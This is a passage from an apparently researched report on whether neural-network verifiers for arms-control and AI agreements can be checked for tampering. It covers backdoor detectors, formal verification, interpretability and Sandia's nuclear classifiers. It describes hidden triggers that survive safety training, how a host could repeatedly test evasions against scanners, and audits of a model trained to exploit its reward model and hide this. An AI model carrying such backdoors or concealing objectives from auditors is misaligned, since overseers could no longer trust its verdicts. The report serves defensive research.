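They illustrate the method with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on 15% of inputs. Suppose a user wants 17 + 25, keeping only the last two digits of every result. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60 instead of 17 + 25. The answers are 77 and 65 (−35 plus 100). The user then asks for 77 + 65, which gives 142, or 42 after dropping the first digit. Each question on its own is about randomly chosen numbers, so a fault on 17 + 25 has no effect.

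All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to machine learning, with guarantees that hold even against undetectable triggers. The guarantees depend on the correct answers following a simple enough pattern, but they require no access to the weights and no assumptions about the suspect model that a user cannot check directly. The paper covers answers close to a linear or polynomial formula, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

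A verifier for AI agreements would probably fall outside these classes. If a short formula could decide whether a training record breaks the rules, the two sides would not need a network with a billion parameters. There is also no obvious way to split a record into random-looking parts and reconstruct the verdict from the answers for those parts, as the method does with a sum. The method might suit a warhead verifier better, because that verifier's input is a list of counts and a simple rule may work nearly as well as a network.

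More training is another possible way to remove a trigger, but it is not dependable. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove planted triggers, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker can build some undetectable triggers to survive further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialized method, targeted latent adversarial training, did better in tests without requiring knowledge of the trigger. But an inspector who does not know the trigger cannot easily check whether the training worked.

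### What current detectors catch

Most triggers that researchers plant in language models are not cryptographically hidden, and recent detectors find many of them. Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, works because tampered models tend to memorize the examples used to plant the trigger. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate turns in a chat, which can make the model repeat fragments of those examples. The scanner then searches the fragments for recurring strings and tries each one as a trigger, checking whether the model concentrates on the string almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and whether the model's output becomes unusually predictable.

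According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 tampered models (88%) that had a fixed response to the trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, a range that includes the size a verifier might have. Because 13 clean models is a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for a clean test record.

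False alarms need not be a serious problem with this scanner, because it outputs candidate triggers that the inspector can test. The inspector can add a candidate to records that clearly break the rules and see whether the verdict changes to "pass". The host can repeat the experiment, so both sides could check the evidence from a successful find. A scan that finds nothing provides no comparable proof that the verifier is honest.

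*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, because models have countless harmless behaviours that resemble triggers, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt tells them to. A verifier is an easier case, since the inspector knows that a cheating host wants a false "pass". However, Microsoft's scanner looks for output that becomes unusually predictable, and a verifier that only answers "pass" or "fail" is already predictable, so the signal might be weaker. Nobody appears to have tested this.

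Other detectors have good results with similar limits:

- *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, gives the BAIT scanner an average score of 0.98, against 0.61 for the methods it compares. The score is the chance that a random tampered model looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 would be guessing. It does not fix a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because both depend on where the user sets the threshold.
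- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), from November, describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It flagged every tampered model in the study. It also flagged two of six clean models, which had merely been through slower training than the others. A correction removed both false alarms without missing any tampered model, but with only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to 39%.
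- Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, and then look for prompts on which the two still differ. In one tampered model, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. In another, whose trigger required two conditions at once, they scored only 7 above. The researchers report how high the relevant prompts ranked, not how many models the method would catch.

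The method of Haselhorst and colleagues can give clues about a trigger even if no test prompt contains it, because prompts with a similar meaning also score higher. It can't give such clues when the trigger is a random 64-bit string, because no other prompts are similar to it in meaning. The method also brings back the need for a trusted reference. As a comment on *You can catch sleeper agents* points out, the comparison can't detect a hidden behaviour that every reference model has inherited. This could happen if the host and inspector built their verifier from a public model that one of them had already tampered with, then used related models as references.

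Benchmark results may not carry over to unfamiliar models. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested more than 30,000 models and found that existing detectors that work without clean data failed on most pre-trained ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues question whether high benchmark accuracy will hold in practice. To test this, they vary how the attacker plants the trigger. The two false alarms in the fine-tuning study are a small example of how much such details can matter.

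A state would also know which detectors the inspector was likely to use. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one attack designed to evade their own method, and it failed to hide the trigger without weakening it. A host could secretly try many more on a replica of the joint project. Suppose each attempt independently had a 12% chance of getting past the inspector's scanner, which is the share of tampered models that Microsoft's scanner missed. The host would need about eight attempts on average to find one that worked, and 20 attempts would give it a 93% chance of finding at least one.

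## Whether the weights can be read or proved correct

Because the inspector has the complete weight file, they can do more than run the network and watch for signs of tampering. They can try to prove mathematically that the network behaves in a certain way on every input in some range (formal verification), or try to explain what the parts of the network compute (interpretability).

### Splitting a network into cases

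A very small network shows how such a proof works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two units whose outputs it adds together:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = u₁ + u₂

Units in many large networks work the same way. They add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with 0.

Suppose the two sides want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs. A quick approach is to bound each part in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so u₁ lies between 0 and 1. So does u₂, which means the output is at most 2. That bound is true but too loose, because it doesn't account for the two units never both being large at once.

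Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then u₂ is 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₂ > x₁, then u₁ is 0 and the output is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

In each case, every unit is fixed as either on or off, so the network is a linear formula and its maximum is easy to find. But a network with n units can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

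Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, as are many hard logic puzzles. A network can directly encode such a puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. The unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. For a network built from hundreds of these units, checking whether the output can reach a certain value amounts to checking whether the puzzle has a solution. No known method solves every such puzzle quickly.

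The result concerns the hardest networks, so it matters less for a treaty, where the two sides can choose which network to use. If their software cannot finish a proof for one network, they can train another.

### What provers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 provers, programs that search for such proofs, did on a shared set of problems. The best ones avoid most of the case-splitting by bounding each unit with linear formulas in the inputs and splitting into cases only where the bounds are too loose. The linear formulas keep some of the connection between units that plain ranges lose.

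Provers have improved considerably since 2017. One set of problems comes from early work on aircraft collision avoidance and uses networks of 300 units that advise a pilot which way to turn. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three provers settled all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem, by either proving the property or finding an input that violates it.

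| Networks | Parameters | Property | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes to a given image leave its label the same | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 | The same | 200 of 200 proved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Safety rules over ranges of flight conditions | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
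| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety rules hold in every state | 6 proved, 6 refuted |

The network in the first row has 138 million parameters, not so far from the size of a billion-parameter verifier, but its 18 proofs cover only small neighbourhoods of particular images. They would remain true if the network mislabelled every other image. The proofs that cover every possible state are in the last row, where the networks have a few thousand parameters and between two and six inputs. The competition also included some much larger networks with only two inputs, but many of their weights are zero and the property to be proved was a single inequality.

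A local proof could still be valuable if the inspector chose the neighbourhood well. For example, the inspector could take a record that breaks the rules and let the four word-pieces at one agreed place vary freely. A proof that the verdict always stays "fail" would rule out all 2⁶⁴ possible triggers at that place in that record, which random testing could not do. The provers are a long way from doing this for a large language model. The two vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make proofs easier. One prover, ACT, solved all 200 problems for these two models, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 123.

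The sentence classifiers come closest to what a treaty verifier would do. One of them has to recognize when a user asks whether a chatbot is a robot. A separate, much larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the 4,000-parameter classifier then processes. The proof covers only the classifier. A host could hide a trigger in the larger model that makes it turn a forbidden record into the numbers for an innocent one, and the proof would still hold.

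### Trusting the prover

An inspector also has to trust the software that produced the proof. Eight of the 13 provers, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample; the winner gave one. Rounding also raises doubt, because many provers model the network with exact numbers, while the network itself runs in floating-point arithmetic. A verifier that used whole numbers throughout would avoid this problem, provided the prover modeled the same whole-number calculation.

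The better remedy for faulty provers is to have them write each proof in a form that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition. Checking a proof is usually much simpler than finding one, so the two sides could use any prover they liked and authenticate only the checker, which would be closer to a short program that both sides can read.

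Each side could also build its own prover and compare answers, much as the UK and Norway built two prototypes. Building a prover no longer takes much work. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, gave no wrong answers, and two people at Stony Brook University made it in about two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code.

### A proof needs something to prove

For the IBX II, the chi-squared formula is the specification. An inspector could try to prove that, for every spectrum the detector might record, the program adds up the twelve terms correctly and compares the total with the agreed threshold. Physicists can debate separately, on paper, whether the formula is a good way to recognize a warhead.

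An AI verifier might be required to report only true violations. A prover cannot use this requirement until someone defines a violation as an exact condition on the contents of a record. That would be easy for a rule that limits the computing power a training run may use, but nobody knows how to write such a condition for a rule that a model may not help with cyberattacks.

In each row of the table, researchers could define precisely what counts as correct. An altered picture of a dog should get the same label as the original. A control system should keep a vehicle within fixed limits, and the laws of motion determine whether it does. No such definition exists for an expert's judgement about a thousand lines of code. A collection of expert judgements is a test set, so an inspector who uses one is testing the network, not proving it correct.

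The two sides could still prove narrower properties, for example that the date on a record never affects the verdict, or that more computing power never turns a "fail" into a "pass". The second kind can be proved for some networks. One group of problems in the competition, on networks that help run databases and video streaming, included checks that a larger input never gives a smaller output. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the group, on networks with up to 37 million parameters. Each proof would block one family of triggers, such as the time-of-day trigger that activated malicious code in the radiation detector between 2 and 3 pm. But a host who knew which properties had been proved would choose a trigger they did not cover.

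### From an explanation to a proof

Interpretability researchers hope to learn what a network is doing from its weights, without a full specification in advance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much such an explanation can establish by turning it into a proof of model performance, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has about 8,300 parameters, one layer and one attention head, a component that sets how much weight each input number gets. There is a short explanation of how the network finds the largest number. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one smaller, and the network then copies the number with the most weight. For the input 10, 9, 9, 9,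 the 10 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53% of the total weight.

There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so Gross and colleagues could run each network on all of them. They then used the explanation to write much shorter proofs:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat weighting and copying as separate steps | 34 million | 95.3% |
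| Also use the pattern in the weighting | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, which shows that the explanation captures something real. But the explanation is not exact, so the guarantee weakens as the proof relies more on it. The weights also contain small irregularities that look like noise. Removing one of the minor parts made almost no difference to accuracy, but a proof has to cover the worst way all the irregularities could combine.

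That pessimism is appropriate for an inspector, because a rival who trained the network may have deliberately arranged what looks like noise. Even the 95.3% guarantee allows up to nearly 800,000 wrong answers across the 17 million inputs, and a host needs only one of them to cheat.

Later researchers produced similar proofs for networks that do modular addition (where numbers wrap around as on a clock) and related algebra. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that people have had to write them by hand.

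### How quickly full explanation breaks down

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has looked for the point at which neural networks can no longer be fully explained. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

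The smallest of these has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. The researchers split its inputs into six regions, as in the two cases above. In four regions they showed that the network is always right. In the other two, it compares the numbers using weights that match to about one part in 2,000. From this they calculated an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

This method does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with network depth. ARC therefore defines full understanding strictly. The checks an explanation requires and the surprise that remains afterwards, both measured in bits, should total no more than the information that training put into the weights. A list of billions of separate cases would fail this test even if every entry were correct.

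By that standard, ARC "more-or-less" understands a network with 32 parameters. The next network its researchers studied seriously has 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what several of its 16 internal units do, such as tracking the largest number so far, but most of the others have too many connections to analyze. They understood the task well enough to build a more accurate network by hand, but still could not explain the trained one.

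ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random inputs. So even for a network this small, reading the weights is not yet as efficient as ordinary testing, and it has not revealed anything that testing misses.

### Reading parts of a language model

Other researchers accept a partial explanation so that they can study networks that handle real text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the network easier for a person to follow.

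The researchers defined 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The researchers then worked through three circuits by hand, spending roughly a day on each. One circuit, which has nine connections, closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. An early layer detects the opening mark and records whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that information from earlier in the text.

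Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause the mistake, and they also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability. An inspector would want to find weaknesses this way, by reading the weights and then running the network to confirm them.

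But the four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. The other 32 do something else. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple. Their method also starts from a task the researcher already has in mind, and nobody would think to define a task around a trigger they had never seen.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task in advance. They set one weight at a time to zero and record which predictions change over a large body of text. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, and they test the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in one of OpenAI's sparse models, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m,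 an ordinary language model with about 70 million parameters.

Those figures only concern when a weight matters, not what it computes. A hostile host could also exploit the method's reliance on ordinary text. The method finds a weight's purpose from its effect on such text, but a weight that serves only a hidden trigger may have no effect there, so it would look like one of the many weights that hardly matter.

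The most ambitious attempt of 2026 is *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues. They split each weight matrix of an ordinary language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into a sum of many simple pieces. They look for pieces such that the model needs only a few for any given input. To check that the others are unnecessary, they search for the combination of removals that does the most damage and train the pieces to withstand it. Most earlier checks of this kind removed pieces at random.

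Many of the resulting pieces have recognizable functions, and some can be traced through the network to show how it predicts "his" or "her" or closes a bracket. The researchers also rewrote by hand the part that predicts words for emotions, and the model's behavior changed as they expected.

The pieces and a small remainder add up to the original weights, so this covers the whole network, but most of the work remains because somebody has to understand thousands of pieces and how they interact. The search for damaging removals can also miss sabotage, because it uses ordinary text. If the trigger never occurs in that text, the pieces that respond to it count as unnecessary.

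### Audits for something planted

An inspector can catch a cheat without explaining the whole network, and some experiments test this narrower skill directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using a mixture of questioning the model, searching its training data and examining its internal activity. The team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and the training data.

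That is a good result for inspectors, who would have both in a joint project. But the hidden objective affected the model's answers to many ordinary questions, which a narrow trigger would not do. All four teams also studied the same tampered model, so the experiment does not show how often they would have reported tampering in a model that had not been tampered with.

*AuditBench* (2026) repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 language models with various hidden behaviours and an AI agent as the investigator. The agent did best with tools that only question the model from outside, especially those that use other models to generate varied prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped. Several tools that worked well on their own did not make the agent more successful. Models trained more thoroughly against confessing were harder to audit, and a state preparing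 a verifier for a rival would probably train it thoroughly.

### What two rivals could both accept

Optimists can point to fast progress. Gross and colleagues explained toy networks with 8,300 parameters in 2024, and two years later Bushnaq and colleagues were decomposing a small but real language model. AI systems now do much of the tedious work, such as writing rules for individual weights or the code for a prover. If they learn to write the proofs too, the obstacle that *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes could disappear.

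The sceptical reply is that averages don't help against an opponent who chooses where to hide. If an inspector understands 90% of a network, a host will use the remaining 10%. Partial explanation still has some use, because it may force the host into more elaborate methods that are easier to get wrong. But it can't give the inspector the assurance that comes from reading a whole program.

A treaty adds another difficulty, since both governments have to accept the findings. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that attempts to reverse-engineer networks have not yet produced results that are accepted across the field. If specialists who work together disagree, rival states will too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that researchers have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description" of a network.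 Without one, the two sides would struggle to specify in advance how much explanation is enough, and an inspector could always treat the unexplained part as suspicious while the host dismissed it as noise.

Some findings would avoid this dispute. If studying the weights leads an inspector to a working trigger, both sides can run it and see the verdict change. A proof that a simple program can check is also hard to dispute. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes attaching machine-checkable certificates to explanations of each block of a transformer, then combining them into statements about the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends explanations of a transformer's attention from a single input to all inputs within a small distance of it. These methods make explanations more rigorous, but searching near a known input is still a poor way to find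 an unknown trigger.

Explaining individual verdicts would not solve the problem either. In PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021), Mark Greaves, a scientist at the US laboratory, says that an AI system for detecting nuclear proliferation must at least explain its results so that people can check them. An information barrier rules this out, because an explanation of why a record failed would reveal what was in it. So even an inspector who can study the weights can't see the reasons for the verdict on a particular record.

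### The largest network anyone has fully explained

By ARC's standard, the largest network anyone has more or less fully explained has 32 parameters. Looser standards allow somewhat larger ones. Gross and colleagues established the exact accuracy of networks with about 8,300 parameters, but only by trying every input. The provers in the 2026 competition showed that safety rules hold in every state for control networks with up to about 4,000 parameters. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) gives exact, error-free solutions for some logical operations in very small networks.

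A verifier with a billion parameters would be about 30 million times larger than ARC's network, but size is only part of the difficulty. The 432-parameter network on which ARC failed takes up 1,728 bytes at four bytes per parameter, less than half the size of the IBX II's program. A person wrote that program in steps that another person can follow, but training produced no such steps in the network.

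## What is lost by choosing a smaller verifier that can be inspected

An inspector who cannot check a billion parameters could ask for a verifier with fewer. A smaller network takes less compute to run, but it may be no easier to understand. A million parameters would be very few for a language model, but ARC's researchers got stuck trying to understand a network with 432.

A verifier is inspectable if a person can follow its whole decision rule, even if that rule involves many numbers. In *Prototype for Unclassified Radioisotope Algorithm*, Padilla, Valencia and colleagues (2020) describe a Sandia radiation detector that uses lists of 1,024 weights, one for each energy channel. They generated 214,131 of these lists, or about 219 million weights, which is three times the size of the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart. Yet every weight comes from one short rule, in which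 the program compares the spectrum of a wanted material with that of an unwanted one and writes +1 where the first has clearly more counts, −1 where it has clearly fewer, and 0 otherwise. An inspector with the same spectra could recalculate any weight by hand and would know why it has that value. Repeating a neural network's training can also reproduce its weights, but it doesn't explain why they have those values.

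### Two verifiers for the same job

Sandia engineers later tried training the weights instead. They built two verifiers that decide whether a source of gamma rays contains weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. One is a simple sum and the other includes a neural network, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what is lost by choosing the more readable one.

*List Mode Inference Using Linear Classifiers for Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Padilla, Komkov and colleagues, 2023) describes the simple verifier, a linear classifier. It keeps a running score for each of four categories: weapons-grade uranium, weapons-grade plutonium, layered combinations of the two metals, and everything else. The detector assigns each gamma ray to one of 8,127 energy channels, and the program adds that channel's weight for each category to the matching score. After an agreed number of gamma rays, the category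 with the highest score is the verdict.

An invented version with three channels and two scores shows the arithmetic:

| Channel | Adds to "weapons-grade" | Adds to "other" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose four gamma rays arrive, in channels 1, 1, 2 and 3. The "weapons-grade" score is 2 + 2 − 1 + 0 = 3 and the "other" score is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the verdict is "weapons-grade". Collecting the whole spectrum first and then multiplying by the weights would give the same totals, so the device never has to store the spectrum, which is the secret the host most wants to protect.

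An ordinary neural network cannot work this way, because its units do more than add. A unit that replaces negative totals with 0 turns 3 − 2 into 1. If it handled the 3 and the −2 separately, it would get 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

The full classifier has 32,512 parameters, counting one constant for each score. That is a lot more than the 12 bins of the IBX II, but each weight measures how strongly a gamma ray of a given energy counts for or against a class. A gamma ray adds the same amount to a score whatever other gamma rays arrive, so the score for a mixture is the weighted average of the scores for its ingredients. An inspector could calculate the score of every known isotope, behind various kinds of shielding, and look for any that score suspiciously well.

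The host can do the same calculation. Suppose a fake misses a "weapons-grade" verdict by 0.1 points per gamma ray, and some harmless isotope emits gamma rays that each add 5 points towards that verdict. The fake would pass if the isotope supplied 2% of the counts. Authentication would not reveal the deception, because nobody would have tampered with the device.

Komkov, Hecht and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification*, describe the other design, the "buffered classifier". It also starts by adding up weights, but the best version keeps 1,024 running totals instead of four. After the measurement, a neural network with layers of 64 and 32 units turns these totals into a verdict. The researchers trained the system both to classify well and to make the original spectrum hard to reconstruct. Human analysts could not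 identify any of the reconstructions they saw, but the researchers left a rigorous proof for later.

| Verifier | Parameters | Training spectra | Test spectra | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 32,512 | 41,595 | 5,136 | 83% |
| Buffered classifier | About 8.4 million | 72,857 | 8,096 | 86% |
| Neural network without the buffer | Not given | 72,857 | 8,096 | 89% |

Padilla and colleagues list these three accuracies together in conference slides on the project. At face value, the readable design is three points less accurate than the buffered one and six points less accurate than an unrestricted network.

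The comparison is not quite fair to the linear classifier, which had little more than half as much training data and had to learn four classes rather than two. The 86% also gives equal weight to both classes, which the 83% apparently does not. The gap between the two designs is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from luck in the choice of test spectra, but the extra training data could account for some of it. Padilla and colleagues also tried decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, apparently on the same data as the linear classifier. The best of these scored 83.07%, against 83.13% for the linear classifier.

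All the spectra were simulated without the random variation of real counts and with the same background radiation throughout. Real measurements would probably be harder for all three designs.

Neither paper explains how an inspector would authenticate the device. Padilla and colleagues call linear classifiers "highly interpretable" but leave authentication to future work. Komkov and colleagues say their design could become a "transparent yet secure and trustworthy" method, but the part after the buffer alone has about 68,000 parameters, over 150 times as many as the network that defeated ARC. *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, a summary of the finished project by Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, reports an accuracy of over 90%. It still identifies the difficulty of developing a barrier that can be authenticated as the crux of the problem.

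### What 83% accuracy would mean in an inspection

Suppose a host presents 1,000 containers, of which 20 hold fakes, and the verifier is equally accurate on real and fake items:

| Accuracy | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 17 | 3 | 167 |
| 86% | 17 | 3 | 137 |
| 89% | 18 | 2 | 108 |
| 99% | 20 | 0 | 10 |

At 83% accuracy, the light turns red for 184 containers, and only about one in eleven of those holds a fake. The inspector cannot tell which ones do because the barrier hides the data. The host would have to open all 184 or persuade the inspector to disregard most of the red lights, and the second option would help a cheating host. The unrestricted network would still produce 108 false alarms. The readable design makes the problem worse, but none of the three designs would be good enough by itself.

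Measuring each container again would not help much. Repetition corrects random errors, but these simulations had no random variation, so the classifier would give the same wrong answer every time. Its most common mistake was classifying other material as weapons-grade uranium. The researchers set the threshold at 90% enrichment, and their test set contained a lot of uranium just below it, with a spectrum nearly identical to that of weapons-grade uranium.

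The actual number of false alarms would therefore depend on what was in the containers. If the 980 real warheads were all of one type, the classifier might pass almost all of them or fail almost all of them.

The template test in the IBX II did much better with far simpler arithmetic. It correctly told its two test objects apart in all 300 measurements. But it only had to decide whether an item matched one reference. The Sandia classifiers had to recognize any weapons-grade material behind any shielding, and distinguish it from reactor plutonium, less enriched uranium and mixtures of up to three of 184 other isotopes.

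Sandia's 2020 prototype shows the effect of the question more directly, because the researchers tried the same method on both kinds of task. They found it "extremely effective" at telling two particular sources apart. They then used it to look for barium-133, a stand-in for weapons material, among many other sources. They originally planned to report a match if any one of thousands of weight lists indicated a match, but this rule gave a positive result for every measurement.

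After the researchers changed how they counted matches, the simulated accuracy for barium was 90%. A device that always reported "absent" would have scored 88%, because only about 12% of the cases contained barium. The prototype detected 73% of the barium cases and, in a similar test, only 15% of the radium-226 cases.

Narrowing the question can thus matter more than adding a neural network, although a template test still needs a trusted reference item. Some nuclear questions are also hard to narrow. In *Object Detection of Components in a Radiograph for Treaty Verification*, Marshall, Komkov and Brubaker (2023) wanted to check whether certain components were present in an X-ray image without letting a person see it. They found no widely accepted way to automate this, so they used deep learning.

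### Which questions about AI a short program can settle

Agreements on AI would raise questions of both kinds:

| Question | What the verifier has to do |
|---|---|
| Does the data centre have the declared number of chips? | Compare two numbers |
| Is this model on the approved list? | Compare hashes |
| Did this model produce this output? | Run it again and compare |
| Did the training run stay below the limit on computation? | Multiply and compare |
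| Did the model score below the limit on a multiple-choice test? | Count the matching answers |
| Does this code implement a banned training method? | Work out what the code does, however someone has written it |
| Is this set of experiments prohibited research? | Work out what the experiments are for |
| Would this output help with a cyberattack? | Judge its use to an attacker |

The first five need only a short program once the verifier has reliable data. For example, training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word-piece of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion word-pieces would need:

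6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

If the limit is 10²⁵, the run passes. Both sides can check that on paper, but they still need evidence that the host declared the right numbers and has no other data centre.

The last three questions have no such formula. A short program could search code for the names of functions used in a banned training method, but the host could rename them. It could compare training files with the hashes of forbidden documents, but changing one comma would give a document a new hash. A set of experiments is even harder to check, because each one might look innocent and only the combination reveals the researchers' aim.

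The rules that Baker and colleagues consider for AI agreements differ in how much judgment they require. Checking a required disclosure of how much computation a model used is mostly arithmetic. But a requirement to follow safe practices during development could cover model designs, training data and code, and a person or a machine would have to judge whether the host's practices qualified.

### How well readable models handle judgement

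The best-known defence of readable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She would rather make serious decisions with a model that people can read than use an opaque model and a second method to explain it. She argues that the choice of algorithm tends to make little difference on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and blood pressures.

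Recent tests support her. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 structured datasets. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model that essentially adds up a separate curve for each input, had the highest average score for ranking positive cases above negative ones, 0.919 out of 1. Two leading opaque methods each scored 0.917. More compact readable models scored 0.006 to 0.014 lower than these three, so keeping the rule short reduced performance slightly.

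*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting heart disease from health surveys. The same kind of readable model scored 0.843, against 0.844 for the best opaque one. It processed data from 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the opaque model took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

Choosing a readable method still takes some trial and error. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests sixteen such methods on 216 datasets and finds that the ones designed to produce the shortest rules take much longer to train. Two governments could easily handle the longer training.

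These results are encouraging for a warhead verifier, whose input is a list of counts. Text and code are different because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A simple readable model for text gives each word or short phrase a weight and adds up the weights, much as the Sandia classifier does with gamma rays. If it weighs only single words, it cannot distinguish "train on the public files, not the secret ones" from "train on the secret files, not the public ones".

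How much this matters depends on the task. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) compared a word-counting model with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the first three tasks below. The last two rows come from *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025), which used GPT-4o-mini.

| Task | Word-counting model | Language model |
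|---|---|---|
| Sort news by topic | 80% | 90% |
| Identify one of seven emotions | 31% | 39% |
| Predict credit risk from financial records | 62% | 51% |
| Rate Amazon reviews | 57% | 75% |
| Recognize offensive posts | 79% | 78% |

Word counting does about as well as a language model when certain words indicate the answer, as they often do in offensive posts, but it does worse when the answer depends on how the words fit together. On the credit records, which are structured data written out as text, the language model did little better than chance. Butler and colleagues tested on only about 100 examples at a time, so small differences in the first three rows mean little. Both language models are also well behind the best current ones, which would probably widen the gap on ordinary text.

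For a single narrow question that stays the same, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) recommends word counting if losing a few points of accuracy is acceptable. A treaty question might be narrow, but the host has a strong reason to change how it writes its records. *Baszta* (2026), a study of software that flags harmful text in Polish, suggests how far scores could then fall. A word-counting model scored 0.87 out of 1 on familiar text and 0.46 on text from a new source, while a neural network fell from 0.91 to 0.50. The host's secret records would also be new to the verifier, so a drop like this could matter more than the gap between the two models.

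Judging code is closer to what an AI agreement would need. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) finds that small language models struggle to tell whether a program is correct, and that even GPT-4-turbo, the best model in the study, often judges incorrectly.

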